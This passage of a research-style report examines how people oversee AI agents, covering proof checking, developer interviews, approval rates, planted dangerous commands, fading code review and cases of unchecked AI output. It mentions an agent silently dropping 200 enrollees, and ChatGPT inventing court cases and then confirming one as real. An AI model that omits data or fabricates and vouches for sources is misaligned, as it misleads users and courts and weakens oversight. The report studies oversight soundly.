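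The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the source files couldn't have interfered. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked for other ways someone could fake a proof, such as adding its conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or changing a definition in the Mathlib library. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and that all 8,322 Mathlib files are identical to the official ones. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, but others can repeat them with ordinary software instead of relying on its account.

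Only the first question calls for human judgement about mathematics, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, the zeta function is zero at every negative even number, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. Suppose someone wrote the formal statement for real numbers instead of complex ones. It would then state that every real zero other than the negative even numbers equals 1/2. The function has no other real zeros, so this statement is true and fairly easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be unproved.

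People therefore had to judge only a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines. They had done so before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. But the checks don't explain the proof, so mathematicians who want to use its main ideas elsewhere still have to work them out.

On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. If they had found none, mathematicians would still have had to read all 940 pages.

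### What is left for the manager to judge

Few agents work on questions that experts have already stated formally. The charity had no formal statement of its question, which was whether its job-training course helps people find work. Its agent could have proved in Lean that 180 out of 300 is a higher proportion than 250 out of 500. The proof would have been valid, but the comparison would still have misled the charity because the agent had left out 200 people who enrolled.

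A prompt about assumptions might have made the manager ask about those people, but only if the manager had happened to choose the step that removed them. The manager would still have had to judge the whole report. Clearer writing would have changed even less, because the report was already easy to follow.

A critic could have saved the manager work by pointing out that 200 of the 500 people were missing, which the manager could have confirmed within a minute. But if the critic had missed the problem, the manager would have had just as much to check and might have felt less need to check it.

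An automatic rule could have stopped the agent whenever it removed more than 5% of the records. The manager wouldn't have had to read anything until that happened, and the rule would have worked just as well if the manager was tired. But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and it could only have shown that people were missing. The charity would still have had to decide whether it wanted to know about everyone it offered a place or only those who finished the course.

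## Evidence from real work: observation, surveys and case reports

Unlike most participants in the experiments, people who use agents at work choose their own tasks, know the background and live with the results. They also have deadlines, and usually nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Evidence from real work therefore shows how people check better than it shows how many errors they miss. Much of this evidence comes from software development, where tools automatically record who wrote, changed and approved what.

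### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The study relies on the developers' own accounts, because the researchers didn't watch them work.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work, possibly because the small jobs finished quickly. They also reviewed the result, which was the kind of oversight they mentioned most often.

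Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the code set it. When an agent fixed a fault, developers also felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. They used four shortcuts to save time.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the plan instead of the work | The agent may not have followed the plan |
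| Rely on passing tests | The tests may not cover what matters |
| Skim the code, the agent's reasons or its summary | Skimming finds what looks odd, and a summary can leave things out |
| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar field | The reader is least able to recognise an error there |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but said they were no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answers more when they agreed, though this doesn't catch mistakes that both agents make.

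One developer took no shortcuts and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which is sensible when a mistake would do little harm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think the shortcuts are necessary because the systems produce more than anyone can read. That is plausible, but interviews can't measure how many errors developers miss when they use the shortcuts. The developers were also experienced and well resourced, so other users may find checking harder. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use agents for the first time and found that the volume of messages overwhelmed them.

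### Who checks the agents that companies deploy

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 survey responses about systems already in use or being piloted. Of those who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% used human checking, 52% used AI judges and 39% used both.

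Only 31 people answered that question, so these figures correspond to 23, 16 and 12 systems. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human checking could be between about 57% and 86%. According to the paper's abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only that they used human checking. Four of the 31 used AI judges without human checking.

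According to the interviews, some teams combine the two methods. An AI judge scores its confidence in each answer, and experts then review the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample can reveal errors in answers that the judge scored highly.

Most teams also kept agents' runs short, which makes each check easier. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, though this figure is from 2025 and may already be out of date. Checking was hardest where outcomes took a long time to appear. An insurance team, for example, learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

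### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans they see. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, but most commands are probably safe, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them.

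Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs and approve 970. The first team receives 30 wrong outputs and rejects all of them. The second receives 200 and rejects only 30, so it approves 170 wrong outputs. Both teams approve 97%, but 17.5% of the outputs the second team approves are wrong, compared with none of the first team's.

The approval rate is even less informative when errors are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command will have an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point lower than one who catches none. Rejected plans are also hard to interpret. Users may read plans more carefully than commands, but they may also reject a reasonable plan because they have thought of something better.

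If reviewers find few errors, researchers can't tell whether the work was good or the checking was weak unless they know which outputs were wrong. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Using both would have stopped 943, six more than the automatic check alone.

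Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Repeated requests may have worn down their attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

This is weak evidence of how people behave at work, because Anthropic published the results to promote the automatic check and the testers weren't risking their own projects. The announcement also doesn't include the number of safe commands the check blocked in this experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, although its results suggest they would need something better than a stream of permission requests to do it well.

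### How often users correct an agent

Users intervene more when they talk to an agent than their approvals suggest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

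These corrections show that users notice many problems, but they don't show what share users miss. Someone who never reads the code will still complain when a program crashes, but may not notice a wrong scoring rule. The percentages are approximate because an AI system classified the users' messages.

Users kept about 59% of the code that agents wrote, and 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean better output or less scrutiny. An automatic scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. This favours less scrutiny as the explanation, though the two kinds of session may have involved different kinds of software.

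The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. The experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may simply have become used to it.

### Where review time goes

Software engineers usually review each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone has to accept before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number each engineer completed. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but reviewers couldn't keep up. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

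The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The table combines these percentages with the growth in volume, so its figures are approximate.

| What a person did | For every 100 pull requests before | For the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
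| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. AI reviewers filled part of the gap, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end.

The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes. In the two weeks after the company accepted an AI-written pull request, its author was also no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures would miss slower damage, such as working code that nobody on the team understands well enough to change.

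AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, and drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author. Other research also finds extra work for reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a finding that 9.9% of agent-written methods (small units of code) were deleted during review.

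*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, after similar review times. Most rejections were for reasons other than bad code, such as someone else having already made the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that most rejected agent pull requests had no comments on any line of code. Reviewers may therefore do little checking before they reject a pull request, just as they may before they approve one.

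### Is human review fading?

The company's figures suggest that people review less as agents produce more, but Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite in public projects. In mid-2025, over half of the agent pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people.

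Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. A developer may still have read the code before submitting it, which leaves no record. Many of the agent pull requests also came from projects where people's pull requests may go unreviewed. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's, according to the published counts. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2%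 on people's work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments fell from 1.01 in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

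Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Their strongest argument is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. However, reviewers would show the same pattern if they comment less when they find nothing to fix. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time, which is difficult because the agents were being updated while each reviewer gained experience. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern in the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

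A better test would have reviewers judge the same code at the start and end of the period, or include known errors, as Anthropic did. Without either, the rise in approvals could be a sensible response to better code.

### What workers report in surveys

Surveys cover more professions than software logs, but they depend on people's memory and how the questions are worded. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

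The backlog question supports this only indirectly. A laboratory that tests twice as many hypotheses will still have a growing backlog if AI helps it think of three times as many. The survey came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, and the first two develop AI for scientists. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its own researchers and engineers, likewise describes validation as the new bottleneck. Because Google DeepMind was involved in both, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

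A larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published it with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures are shares of employees, so they don't measure how often either happened. The 66% could include people who skipped checks only on minor tasks as well as people who never check contracts. KPMG also sells advice on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

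Unchecked AI-generated work can shift the burden to whoever receives it. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) called such work "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review*. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month. Recipients estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with.

The survey is weaker evidence. BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, ran it with researchers at Stanford. It asked about AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks substance, so respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. They may have blamed AI for poor work that a person wrote, and missed good work that AI had helped with. The survey does draw attention to the time recipients lose, which the sender's own time savings leave out. If an employee saves 30 minutes by sending an unchecked report and three colleagues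 each spend 20 minutes making sense of it, the company has a net loss of 30 minutes.

### Three cases of unchecked material

Case reports can show how everyone missed a particular error, but not how often this happens. The three below involve generated text, but may not involve an agent working over many steps.

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by Deloitte on an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cost about 440,000 Australian dollars. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that it contained references to research that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors. One of the first he noticed was a book attributed to a colleague who he knew hadn't written it.

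Anyone at Deloitte or the government department could have searched for the book or opened the judgment within minutes. It is not publicly known why nobody did. The revised version disclosed that an AI model had been used, but Deloitte didn't tell the Associated Press whether AI had caused the errors. Deloitte repaid part of its fee, and taxpayers paid the rest. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed. Keeping them may be reasonable if they rested on other evidence, but readers who had seen invented sources had less reason to trust the parts they couldn't check.

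In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books were made up and attributed to real authors. A search of any bookseller's website would have revealed this. A freelance writer had produced the list for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. He told 404 Media that he had used AI and hadn't checked the result, though he had on other occasions. A *Sun-Times* executive said the paper didn't review such supplements because it had assumed that the supplier did. The writer lost his work with King Features, and the newspaper's journalists had to answer for a section they hadn't produced.

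The third case is older but unusually well documented, because a judge questioned the people involved. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, couldn't find one of the decisions, so he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions because he trusted his colleague. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

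Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges named on the invented decisions. The airline's lawyers and the court had already spent time on cases that didn't exist. Schwartz had tried to check the cases, but he accepted another generated answer as confirmation.

In all three cases, the false claims were among the easiest to check, and people found them because they could look up whether a book or judgment existed. If a report had cited real sources but left out the most important one, the same readers might not have noticed. Well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are most common.

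### Who is accountable

Each case involved several people or organisations, but this didn't lead to more checking. The newspaper relied on its supplier, and LoDuca relied on Schwartz. A second reviewer helps only if they look at the evidence themselves rather than relying on the first person's approval.

The court could assign responsibility quickly because a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it. A software team may have no equivalent rule. If one developer starts an agent, an AI system reviews the agent's code and a second developer approves it without comment, each developer can reasonably assume someone else checked it. Teams could ask the person who approves the work to record what they checked, such as "opened all citations, did not test the recommendations". This would take a few seconds and show the next reader where to start checking.

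One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and ignore the code as long as it passed them. This narrows the job to something a person could realistically do, but it moves the difficulty to the tests. The developer admitted that the specification would have to capture exactly what the product's designers wanted.

Reviewers who are held accountable also need enough time to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the company measured success by how many got through. Holding reviewers responsible for every error under those conditions would punish them for a workload they didn't choose. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person's approval.

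### Do people keep the skill to judge?

People seem to get better results from agents when they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When users seemed to be novices at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, experts still succeeded 15% of the time and novices 4%.

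One weakness of the comparison is that an AI system rated both expertise and success from the same conversation, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent. Passing tests also counted as firm evidence of success, though the tests may have missed what mattered.

Even if expertise helps, these results don't show whether people keep it. Developers have traditionally learned how a program works and how experienced colleagues think partly by reviewing code. If AI takes over much of the writing and part of the reviewing, beginners may get less of this practice. Agarwal and colleagues analysed articles and forum posts by practitioners, many of whom worry about this. But these accounts are opinions, and some of the posts may be AI-generated.

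To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test how well the same people work without AI over several years, and compare them with similar people who used it less. None of the field studies above did this. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, which suggests fading attention rather than lost skill.

### Drift and lost oversight

The field evidence gives some support to the prediction that overseers pay less attention as requests pile up. The planted commands are the most direct evidence, and the growth in approvals without comment also supports the prediction. Developers who judge the plan and the test results instead of the code resemble the charity's manager, who knew the state of the work but not the rule behind its main result. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those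 about how to do it. Some decisions about how to do the work, such as how to score an answer, can change what a result means.

The prediction that an agent's version of a task gradually moves away from what people wanted is still untested. Frequent corrections in SWE-chat could mean that users keep the work on course, or that they fix visible faults while accepting an early choice they no longer question. Counting corrections can't distinguish between the two.

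Researchers could compare the finished code with the user's first request and ask the user which differences were deliberate. SWE-chat already contains the first request, the later corrections and the code that users kept. It doesn't record what users would have wanted if they had never seen the agent's first attempt.
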